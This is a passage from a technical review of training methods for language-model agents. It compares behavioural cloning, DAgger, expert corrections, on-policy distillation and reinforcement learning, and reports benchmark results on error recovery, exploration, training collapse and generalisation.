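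Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example without covariate shift. In 99% of cases the right output is 100 fair coin flips, and in the other 1% it is 100 heads. The model has one adjustable number, which strengthens its preference for heads a lot in the rare case and slightly in the common one. Setting this number to 0 gives perfect coin flips and fails only in the rare case. But each rare sequence contributes 100 tokens of large loss, so training sets the number to its maximum of 1, even with more data. The common sequences then average 52.5 heads instead of 50, and the model still almost never produces 100 heads in the rare case.

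For a simple class of models with two possible tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from the number of steps to its square root, roughly from 100 to 10 in this example. They also proved that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that returns a single model from the class can do better in general. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in real language models.

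### DAgger

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, trains an agent on the situations it reaches itself, with an expert supplying the correct actions.

1. Record demonstrations and clone them.
2. Run the current agent in the environment. The expert can take over each step with some probability β, which falls over time.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in every situation the run visited.
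4. Add these situations and answers to all the earlier data, and train the agent on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that performs best on validation runs.

If the agent goes to the counter in the pear kitchen, its next training example pairs a history that includes this trip with the expert's command "go to fridge". The agent therefore learns what to do after its mistake, not to repeat it. Over more rounds, the data come to cover the mistakes this agent makes.

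After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version of the agent has an extra task loss of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The extra loss therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task if mistakes are easy to recover from and some policy can copy the expert in all those situations.

Foster and colleagues proved that consulting the expert brings no general advantage, but DAgger can still help with particular tasks. They constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, and the second action can correct any first one. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which takes many demonstrations, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction in a few attempts. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived,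 but similar situations arise in household tasks. For example, it may be hard to predict which cupboard an expert will open first, but it is easy to learn to move on from an empty one.

The main practical difficulty is that the expert has to be available throughout training. This is demanding for a person, but a stronger language model can fill the role at the expense of more computation. Zhang and colleagues' early-experience method doesn't need an expert throughout training because it trains the model on the results of its own actions.

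### Letting the expert finish

DAgger collects the expert's actions one at a time, so it is hard to check whether the expert's advice would have solved the task. Lauffer and colleagues' on-policy expert corrections address this by letting the expert finish the task. The student starts, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over, with no indication that another model took the earlier steps. They keep the attempt only if the final code passes its tests, and train the student on the expert's steps. In one of their examples, the student spends 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then finds it, writes a fix and tests it.

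The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks whose descriptions and tests people have checked. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had already cloned 2,000 demonstrations.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
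| Corrections, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

Replacing about a third of the demonstrations with corrections, while keeping the number of trajectories almost the same, let the model solve 20 more tasks. This gain is useful but not huge, and differences between evaluation set-ups can be just as large. An earlier model scored 40.2% in its developers' evaluation and 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues evaluated it again.

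The last two rows show how much an agent's own actions can harm training, even when they come from successful attempts. Training on the student's turns removed almost all of the improvement, though it made no difference to a smaller, seven-billion-parameter student. The repetitive attempts, in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row, made up only 3.6% of the data. They still passed the tests, so filtering by final success cannot remove bad steps like these.

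If covariate shift is the problem, corrections that start later should help more, because the student has had more time to drift. Lauffer and colleagues trained students on equal amounts of data in which corrections started early, midway or late, and the students solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of tasks, respectively. The results follow the predicted order, but the early and late groups differ by only eight tasks.

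### Grading every token

In on-policy distillation, the student completes the run alone and the teacher grades every token it wrote. The teacher doesn't need to write anything. It only computes the probability that it would have given each of the student's tokens, and the token's weight in the update is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student chooses the cupboard with probability 0.6 and the fridge with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9. If the student chooses the cupboard, the weight is log(0.05/0.6) = −2.5, so training makes that choice less likely. If it chooses the fridge, the weight is log(0.9/0.1) = +2.2. The average of these weights over the student's choices, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

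Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Cloning is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves.

Frequent feedback can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who trained a cloned model in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The savings may be smaller for agents, since these results come from mathematics problems.

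With agents, a weak student's early runs often fail quickly, so the teacher ends up grading hopeless situations. As a run gets longer, the student can also reach situations that the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's judgement is less reliable. The blog essay *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* lists this "teacher coverage decay" among the method's pitfalls. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

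Another difficulty is that many of an agent's actions are routine and only a few are decisive (*ATOD*, 2026). If every token counts equally, long but unimportant turns dominate the training signal. *TurnOPD* (2026) gradually shifts the weighting so that turns count more equally, and adapts the length of the student's runs. In ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, it reports a better trade-off between accuracy and training time than ordinary on-policy distillation.

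### A direct comparison

Li and colleagues compared these repairs with cloning and GRPO on software tasks. The students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. In their version of DAgger, the teacher takes all the turns in the first round, a random 80% in the second and a random 60% in the last three. They also tested a variant based on an older algorithm, AggreVaTe, in which the student takes up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the attempt.

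The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 tasks that failed to run, and on 100 tasks held out from the training collection.

| Method | 4B, Verified | 4B, held out | 8B, Verified | 8B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 5% | 7.7% | 2% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8% | 8.2% | 4% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 15% | 23.4% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% | 16% |
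| AggreVaTe variant | 24.5% | 16% | 27.3% | 17% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 17% | 29.8% | 19% |

This test is unfair to reinforcement learning because GRPO had no teacher to learn from and trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Still, GRPO achieved little with this amount of data and these weak starting models.

The comparison between DAgger and SFT is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, DAgger solved about 21 more tasks with the smaller model and about 30 more with the larger one. Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so one model's results alone would be only moderately convincing, but DAgger came first in all four columns. The amount of data differed here too. SFT used only the 684 successful teacher attempts, while DAgger collected 512 attempts in each of five rounds and kept every one that ended in a valid submission.

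Li and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the smaller model and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With about 3,000 samples, DAgger solved 20% and on-policy distillation 13%. With more samples, DAgger reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, so more SFT data would probably not have closed the gap.

The experiment also measured how far the smaller student's probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the student reached itself. With SFT, the reverse KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This is consistent with SFT continuing to improve the student on the teacher's path while making its behaviour worse elsewhere. But ordinary overfitting to a small set of demonstrations could also produce the SFT curve, and the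 experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

More on-policy data also wasn't always better in these results. On-policy distillation uses only situations the student reaches alone, yet it did worse than DAgger, in which the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. When the teacher takes 60%, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking five given turns in a row, so it rarely drifts far. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher's turns keep the attempt on course, which lets the student practise in situations where success is still possible. The two methods also give different feedback, since DAgger shows the student what the teacher would have written and distillation only grades what the student wrote.

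Li and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the smaller model's failures by cause. In the table, the success rate among submissions is the share of all tasks solved divided by the share submitted. The last two columns show percentages of the submitted patches that failed.

| Method | Submitted a patch | Success rate among submissions | Edited the wrong file | Syntax or runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
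| No further training | 52.1% | 21% | 21.1% | 6.6% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 22% | 24.9% | 2.8% |
| SFT | 97.6% | 23% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 98.5% | 24% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| AggreVaTe variant | 97.2% | 25% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| DAgger | 97.9% | 28% | 19.7% | 15.9% |

SFT doubled the number of solved tasks, mostly by teaching the model to finish and submit its work. The success rate among submitted patches hardly changed, but the untrained model may have submitted patches mainly for easier tasks, which would hide some improvement. DAgger raised the success rate among submitted patches more than any other method, and its failed patches contained fewer syntax and runtime errors than SFT's.

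Li and colleagues also report why some runs ended without a submission. After on-policy distillation, 44% of these runs got stuck in repetitive loops, and after DAgger, 58% ran out of room for the history. But only about 7 to 13 runs per method ended without a submission after training with a teacher, so these percentages represent about three and six runs.

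## What can exploration find that demonstrations leave out, and when does it fail?

DAgger and similar methods correct a cloned agent by asking an expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, because the agent observes the results of its own actions, including its mistakes. It can learn to recover from errors that appear in no demonstration, and it can find a shorter route than the expert's. But it can only reinforce actions it tries, and language models often try surprisingly few different ones.

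### Recovery and shorter routes

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery by putting Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in the same situations before and after GRPO training. The researchers chose two tasks in which a program can score every step. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and a program calculates the exact value of each move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes code over several turns, and each version's score is the share of tests it passes. For some comparisons, the researchers inserted a wrong action first and looked at what the model did next.

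| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error in which it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

After an error, the trained model's actions were clearly better than the untrained model's, but in ordinary situations they were no better and perhaps slightly worse. This shows that exploration teaches recovery from errors. Without a comparison to a behaviourally cloned model, we can't tell how much more it teaches than demonstrations would.

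An agent that succeeds by fixing its mistakes needs enough turns to fix them. The next table shows how often the same model solved a task in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit. BFCL tests software tool use, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

| Task | Original, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Original, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
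| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

When agents had few turns, the advantage of training disappeared or reversed. The reward in these tasks is the same whether the agent gets a step right on the first try or the third, so training does not favour getting it right the first time. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues got better results by setting a random turn limit for each group of rollouts and telling the model the limit. With a quarter of the full turn limit, results rose from 28.7% to 37.6% in FrozenLake and from 29.2% to 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT. Results at the full limit did not fall.

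Exploration can also make an agent faster. When Xi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy BabyAI tasks, its average attempt shrank from 10.76 turns to 4.19, and from about 625 tokens to 161. Its score on all the test tasks rose from 61.6 to 87.3. Some of the reduction in length must come from fewer failures, since failed attempts often run to the 20-turn limit. BabyAI's standard reward is also lower for slower successes. This may explain why training shortened these attempts but didn't teach the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study to avoid extra turns.

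Training that makes agents faster may also make them overconfident. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failures of their trained agents into eight types. "Confirmation bias", in which the agent sticks to a belief without checking it against what the environment returns, made up more than 10% of failures in every environment. In SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, another 23.8% of failures came from guessing or making things up. The analysis compares familiar with unfamiliar environments, not agents before and after training, so the agents may have been overconfident before training.

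Recovery may also depend on what the agent has practised. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained on such questions failed with its first search, then made its queries more specific and found the answer. An agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same query until it ran out of turns.

### When no attempt succeeds

GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every rollout in a group fails, and in some environments nearly every group fails this way. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a success rate near zero in both WebShop and ScienceWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 34.4% in WebShop, but in ScienceWorld it stayed near zero even after extensive training.

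They then cloned expert demonstrations of ScienceWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. Before any further reinforcement learning, the model solved 18.0% of ScienceWorld tasks. It solved about 38% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning and about 60% after 240. The demonstrations were necessary for any success, though cloning alone produced less than a third of the final success rate.

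RL has far more successes to learn from when a model succeeds once in 100 attempts than once in 100,000, though both rates are "near zero". An untrained model can make a purchase in WebShop by chance, just by clicking visible buttons, whereas ScienceWorld's tasks need many correct commands in a row, chosen from a far larger set. This is a plausible reason for the contrast, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

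Cloning before reinforcement learning is a warm start, although many papers call it a "cold start" after the problem it solves. Whether it is necessary seems to depend on how likely the base model is to succeed without it. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that answer difficult questions by searching, notes that about half of the papers it tabulates skip this stage. One of the papers that include it, on an agent called WebSailor, compared training with and without cloning on complex web tasks and found that cloning led to much higher final performance.

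*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports the opposite for a simpler search agent, which reached about the same final accuracy with or without a warm start. But without one, training sometimes collapsed, and the model began to write garbled commands that the search tool couldn't execute. The model could already answer some questions without a warm start, so the warm start helped only by keeping the format stable.

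A model can get past a cold start without demonstrations. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods on a task that the base model never solved, and the reward stayed at zero with all of them. Mixing easier versions of the task into training worked with only the ordinary reward for a correct answer. This requires a supply of easier tasks that teach the same skills, which a designer can produce more easily for a puzzle than for a broken software project.

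### Measuring exploration exactly

In a household game, it's hard to say how much exploration would have been enough. A bandit problem is simple enough to calculate it. The agent faces several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own hidden average, and presses one at each step. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not pressing the best button every time. A standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), presses the button with the highest value of

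average reward so far + C × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of steps taken, N is the number of times the agent has pressed that button, and C sets how strongly it explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows while a button goes unused, so UCB never gives up on a button for good.

Language models tend to stop exploring early. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on 64 bandit problems, each with ten buttons and 50 steps. When the models reasoned before each choice, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. After about ten steps, they rarely tried a new button and kept pressing the best one they had found.

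This happens even when a model can use the right strategy to work out which button to press. When the researchers told the largest model to write out UCB and calculate its values, it identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In 64% of those cases, it then instead pressed the best button it had already tried.

Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about half of the buttons, and an extra reward for each new button it tried raised this to 70%. Cloning did better when Schmied and colleagues trained the same model on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB, which brought its regret about as low as UCB's. Demonstrations can therefore teach exploration well if the expert explores, but most agents copy scripted solvers and filtered successes, which contain very little exploration.

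*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares cloning and reinforcement learning (RL) on bandits with five buttons, using Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. The cloned model learned from 32,000 UCB decisions with the calculation written out. The RL models each learned from one of three rewards: the bandit's own noisy reward, a less noisy one based on the regret of each choice, or a reward of 1 for each choice that matched UCB's. The table shows the larger model's results on 64 new bandits of 300 steps each. "Greedy choices" are presses of the button with the highest average reward so far. The last column counts runs in which the agent never pressed the best button after step 150.

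| Agent | Reward per step | Best button | Greedy choices | Gave up the best button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| Cloned from UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
| RL, bandit reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 of 64 |
| RL, regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 of 64 |
| RL, reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 of 64 |
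| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |

Every form of training increased the agent's reward and made the agent greedier. Each trained agent also abandoned the best button in a few runs, which the untrained model never did. These counts are far too small to rank the methods, and the cloned agent did so in only one more run than its teacher.

The agent that learned to match UCB shows how this can happen. In 98% of its reasoning it used a formula close to UCB's, but with log(N + 1) in place of log t. With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for a button pressed once is 0.87 at step 20 and 1.19 at step 300. With the altered formula, that bonus stays at 0.42, so a button that gives a low reward on its first press may never be pressed again. The training reward barely penalizes this mistake, because late in a run UCB presses the best-looking button nearly every time, so a greedy agent usually makes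 the same choice.

RL made Schmied and colleagues' model explore more and Chen and colleagues' model exploit more, but the two models started with different weaknesses. The small Gemma model had settled on a few buttons too soon, while the Qwen model, which received a tidy summary of past results, was wasting steps by pressing the best-looking button only 65% of the time. Training pushed each model towards whatever earned more reward within 50 steps. In so few steps, an agent gains little from checking a doubtful button again, and the few runs in which the check would have mattered have little effect on the average reward used for training.

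### Collapse during training

A bandit agent that exploits too early loses a little reward. In longer tasks, a similar loss of variety can ruin the training run. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on a bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In the bandit and Sokoban, reward rose at first and then collapsed. Early in the bandit runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about which choice might be better, but later it repeated the same phrases whatever happened. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap".

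The likely mechanism is a feedback loop. Reward reinforces the wording that happened to precede a success, so more rollouts use it. As the rollouts become more alike, so do their rewards, and comparing them provides less signal to correct the habit. In a FrozenLake run with PPO, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best. The average reward collapsed around step 90, when the updates also became very large. A fall in the spread can therefore be a sign of trouble well before the average reward drops.

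WebShop training didn't collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's prior knowledge of shopping and its high initial reward. For the other tasks, they trained only on the starting positions whose rollouts differed most in reward. Keeping the top three-quarters delayed the FrozenLake collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO runs less.

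In the same runs, the models' reasoning also stopped matching the state. Rewarding a correct move also reinforces any faulty reasoning before it. When reasoning brought no extra reward, the models often skipped it and wrote the action directly.

One might hope to catch this by monitoring entropy, a measure of how varied the model's text is. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show why that can fail. Imagine that the agent in the pear kitchen writes "I should search carefully", then "Let me look around first", then "A systematic search is best". The text varies, but it would suit any kitchen and any object. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

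total variety = dependence on the situation + variety within one situation

Entropy, as developers usually track it, measures the second part, which can stay high while the first falls to zero. *RAGEN-2* calls this "template collapse" and detects it with a guessing test. The test calculates how probable a piece of reasoning is under the model in each of 64 situations, then guesses that it came from the situation where it is most probable. If the reasoning ignores the situation, the guess is right one time in 64. Across training runs, a measure based on this idea had a moderate correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlation for entropy was slightly negative.

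Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to the parts of the update unrelated to the task. Besides the advantage, training often includes a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model and a bonus for varied text. The researchers sorted tasks by how much the reward varied between rollouts. The reward's contribution to the update grew with this variation, while that of the penalty and bonus stayed the same. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the model therefore learns nothing about the task from them, but the penalty and bonus can still move it towards generic text.

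The remedy again is to choose tasks by reward variance. Each round keeps the tasks with the highest variance until they account for a set share of the total. Suppose four tasks have 4, 2, 1 and 0 successes in eight rollouts each. With a share of 75%, training would use only the first two. This selection improved both measured dependence on the situation and performance in planning, mathematics, web and coding tasks. However, the hardest tasks, where exploration is most needed, contribute least to training.

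Agents that use software tools can collapse in a distinct way during reinforcement learning (RL). *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes this collapse to control tokens, the special markers that structure a tool call, which RL can amplify until the calls break down. Training was more stable when it alternated between periods of RL and supervised training than when it combined both in every update.

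Other methods reward variety directly. *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated attempts at a task tend to converge on similar actions even when the text becomes more random. Its agent acts in up to four copies of the environment at once and earns less for an action it has already tried. With seven billion parameters, the agent solved 98.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 61.4% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 77.5% and 35.3% for GRPO. The improvement can't be credited to the diversity reward alone, because the agent was first trained on specially written demonstrations, and an attempt counts as a success if any copy reaches the goal.

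### Discovery or sharpening?

If RL can only reinforce what the model tries, it may only make existing successes more frequent. Researchers test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each task. If the trained model solves more tasks with one attempt but the original catches up with a hundred, training has only made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics in 2025, and the *DeepSeekMath* result described earlier fits it.

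For agents, the newest results suggest the opposite. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions either with GRPO or by cloning expert searches. The test included 100 questions that need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. Each model had 64 attempts per question.

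| Model | Solved at least once | Gained | Lost | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | – | – | 40.1 |
| Cloned | 73 | 3 | 7 | 14.7 |
| GRPO | 81 | 5 | 1 | 45.5 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do and that cloning shrinks it. Too few questions changed to support the first claim. If training had no effect and each of the six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 more often than not. The evidence from comparing GRPO directly with cloning is stronger, since GRPO solved nine questions that the clone missed and missed only one that the clone solved.

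The clone also lost a striking amount of variety, but its demonstrations followed a fixed recipe based on the dataset's annotations, and more varied ones might have preserved more of it. Surprisingly, GRPO didn't improve the model's single-attempt accuracy on these questions. It solved 33.5%, slightly fewer than the original model's 36.3%. A variant with a bonus for finding new combinations of documents gained four questions and lost three, so rewarding exploration didn't help here.

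Zhu and colleagues provide broader evidence. On all four of their tasks, the trained model stayed ahead of the original as the number of attempts grew, provided it had enough turns. On Terminal-Bench, they also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's actions. The average negative log probability was 12.2, against 10.25 for the original's own actions, so the trained agent was mostly doing things that the original might also have done. Yet its successful attempts as a whole were vastly more probable under the trained model than under the original. Part of that gap may reflect changes in wording, because the calculation includes all the reasoning text.

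A small calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a task needs 30 correct steps, and the original model gets each one right with probability 0.8. It completes the task about once in 800 attempts, so it has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.98, the agent succeeds in 55% of attempts. Training has sharpened steps the model could usually do already, but completing the task would usually look like a new ability in a test with 64 attempts, because the original model would probably fail them all.

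Zhai and colleagues also describe their result as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had. In mathematics, where the model answers in one go, Zhu and colleagues cite some work that finds only reweighting and other work that finds new abilities after prolonged training. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new, since a solution that appears once in 800 attempts is little different from one that never appears to someone who has to get a task done.

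Reinforcement learning can build long solutions from steps the model is already reasonably likely to take, as long as some attempts earn a reward along the way. In ScienceWorld, Liu and colleagues' model made too few such attempts, and more training didn't produce them. Most of these experiments trained models with at most nine billion parameters. A larger model should get stuck less often because it starts with more useful steps it is likely to try, but the same limit would apply to any task it never solves by chance.

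## Which method generalises better when the two are compared directly?

A fair comparison of behavioural cloning and RL would start both from the same model, with equal data and computation, and test them on the same new tasks. Few experiments do all of this. Some compare two different networks, and others give one method several times as many examples. Such differences can produce a gap in generalisation that has little to do with the training method.

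### Early comparisons in text environments

In *ScienceWorld*, Wang and colleagues found that DRRN, a tiny network that learned by trial and error, scored higher than an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on expert demonstrations. The test tasks involved new substances, animals and plants, so the agents had to generalise at least a little. Wang and colleagues took the result as support for their hypothesis that agents learn reusable concepts by interacting with an environment.

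The training method was only one of many differences between the two agents. The DRRN trained for 100,000 steps in each of eight copies of the simulator, while the language model never acted in the simulator during training. The language model was also about 7,000 times larger and had a different architecture.

Carta and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same model, Flan-T5, for every agent. The task, walking to a named object, was the simplest in BabyAI-Text. The RL agent took 400,000 steps in the game, and two clones each learned from 400,000 recorded steps. One clone copied the game's scripted bot, which always succeeds, and the other copied the trained RL agent. The researchers then replaced the names of objects and colours with invented words.

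| Agent | Success, familiar words | Success, invented words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 82% | 74% | −8 |
| Clone of the scripted bot | 73% | 63% | −10 |
| Clone of the RL agent | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Random actions | 30% | – | – |

The RL agent outscored the bot's clone with invented words mostly because it was already better at the task with familiar ones. It led by 9 points with familiar words and by 11 with invented ones, so the change of words hurt both agents about equally. The score of the RL agent's clone didn't drop, but that may be chance. The clones' scores have 99% confidence intervals of seven or eight points on either side, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 11 points. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a drop of 8 points from a drop of 10, or reliably distinguish either from no drop.

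The bot's clone scored 27 points below the bot, which was a perfect expert, while the RL agent's clone scored only 13 points below the RL agent, which failed 18% of the time. One possible reason is that the RL agent used the same network as its clone and was given the same short history, so the clone could represent the agent's policy exactly. The scripted bot may have used information that Flan-T5 was never given.

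Invented names are also a mild test of generalisation. Carta and colleagues found that replacing the commands with synonyms nearly destroyed their main RL agent's performance, but they didn't run that test on the cloned agents, so the result doesn't show which method copes better with new commands.

### Rewards without exploration

RL differs from cloning in that it uses rewards and gathers its own data. Offline RL uses rewards but learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, as cloning does. It uses the recorded rewards to estimate how much reward each action leads to, then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. These estimates can be far too high for actions that nobody took in the recordings, because there are no outcomes to correct them. The BCQ algorithm therefore considers only actions that the demonstrators were reasonably likely to take, while CQL lowers the estimates for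 actions outside the data.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared these two algorithms with cloning in WebShop. They trained all three on 452 human shopping trips and tested them on 500 new instructions. Cloning had the highest average score on both the training and the new instructions. BCQ got slightly more purchases completely right on the training instructions, but cloning got more right on the new ones. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that BCQ buys only when its confidence is high, while cloning also buys at lower confidence and so gets partial credit. With longer training, all three methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on the new ones.

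Rewards alone therefore gave no advantage on new instructions. This could be because the skilled shoppers made few mistakes for the rewards to filter out. However, Mediratta and colleagues found the same ranking in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, even when half the data came from a much weaker player. When they trained and tested on a single level with this mixed data, offline RL usually matched or beat cloning. It had learned to use the rewards, but the benefit did not carry over to new levels.

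Ordinary RL with exploration did better than every offline method, including behavioural cloning, on new Procgen levels. The clones learned from the final versions of these same RL agents, so the quality of the expert can't explain the gap. The RL agents also had more experience, which might explain it, since they took 25 million steps in each game and the clones saw one million. But increasing the clones' data to ten million steps from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. Spreading one million steps over more levels helped much more, though some of this gain may have come from the experts, which had also trained on more levels. Procgen agents see images rather than text, but the result suggests that RL's advantage comes more from the variety of its experience than from the reward.

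### The strongest evidence for RL

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on two tasks whose rules can change.

The first task is a card game called GeneralPoints. The model sees four cards and must combine their values into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings are all worth 10 in the training prompts, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. With a king, a 5, a 4 and a 2, the expression 10 + 5 × 2 + 4 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires an expression such as 13 + 5 + 4 + 2.

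In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigates real city streets using instructions that mention landmarks. At each point it turns, goes forward or stops. In training it turns by compass direction, such as "north" or "southeast", but in the test it must use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of games solved in the card game and the share of individual steps that were correct in navigation.

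| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score. The same pattern held for changes in appearance. Training only on black cards with RL raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while doing so with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

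The gains in accuracy per step in text navigation understate the gains in completed routes. If errors at different steps were independent, a model with 80.8% accuracy per step would complete about 12% of ten-step routes, and one with 91.8% accuracy would complete about 43%.

The drop to 1.3%, on the other hand, probably overstates how much the model lost through SFT. "Forward" and "stop" keep their names under the new rule, so a model that merely kept using compass words should still get the straight stretches right. But an attempt ends after two wrong answers at the same point, and the routes printed in the paper begin with a turn, so a model that fails the first turn never reaches the straight stretches.

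The RL result in the table also depends on the starting model, which already got 80.8% of steps right under a rule it had not trained on. Most of the ability to follow the new rule was therefore there before RL began. RL improved that ability, while further SFT removed it. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that SFT had overfitted, with less than 1% accuracy under the new rule, RL could not restore the ability. RL also did not work without any SFT, because the original model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no reward.

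Three features of the set-up favour RL or make it unlike RL in a typical text environment.

- RL received feedback during each attempt. In the card game, a checking program told the model that an answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. SFT saw only single, perfect answers.
- In navigation, the model earned +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. This is much easier to learn from than a single reward at the end, and it requires knowing the correct route in advance, as demonstrations do.
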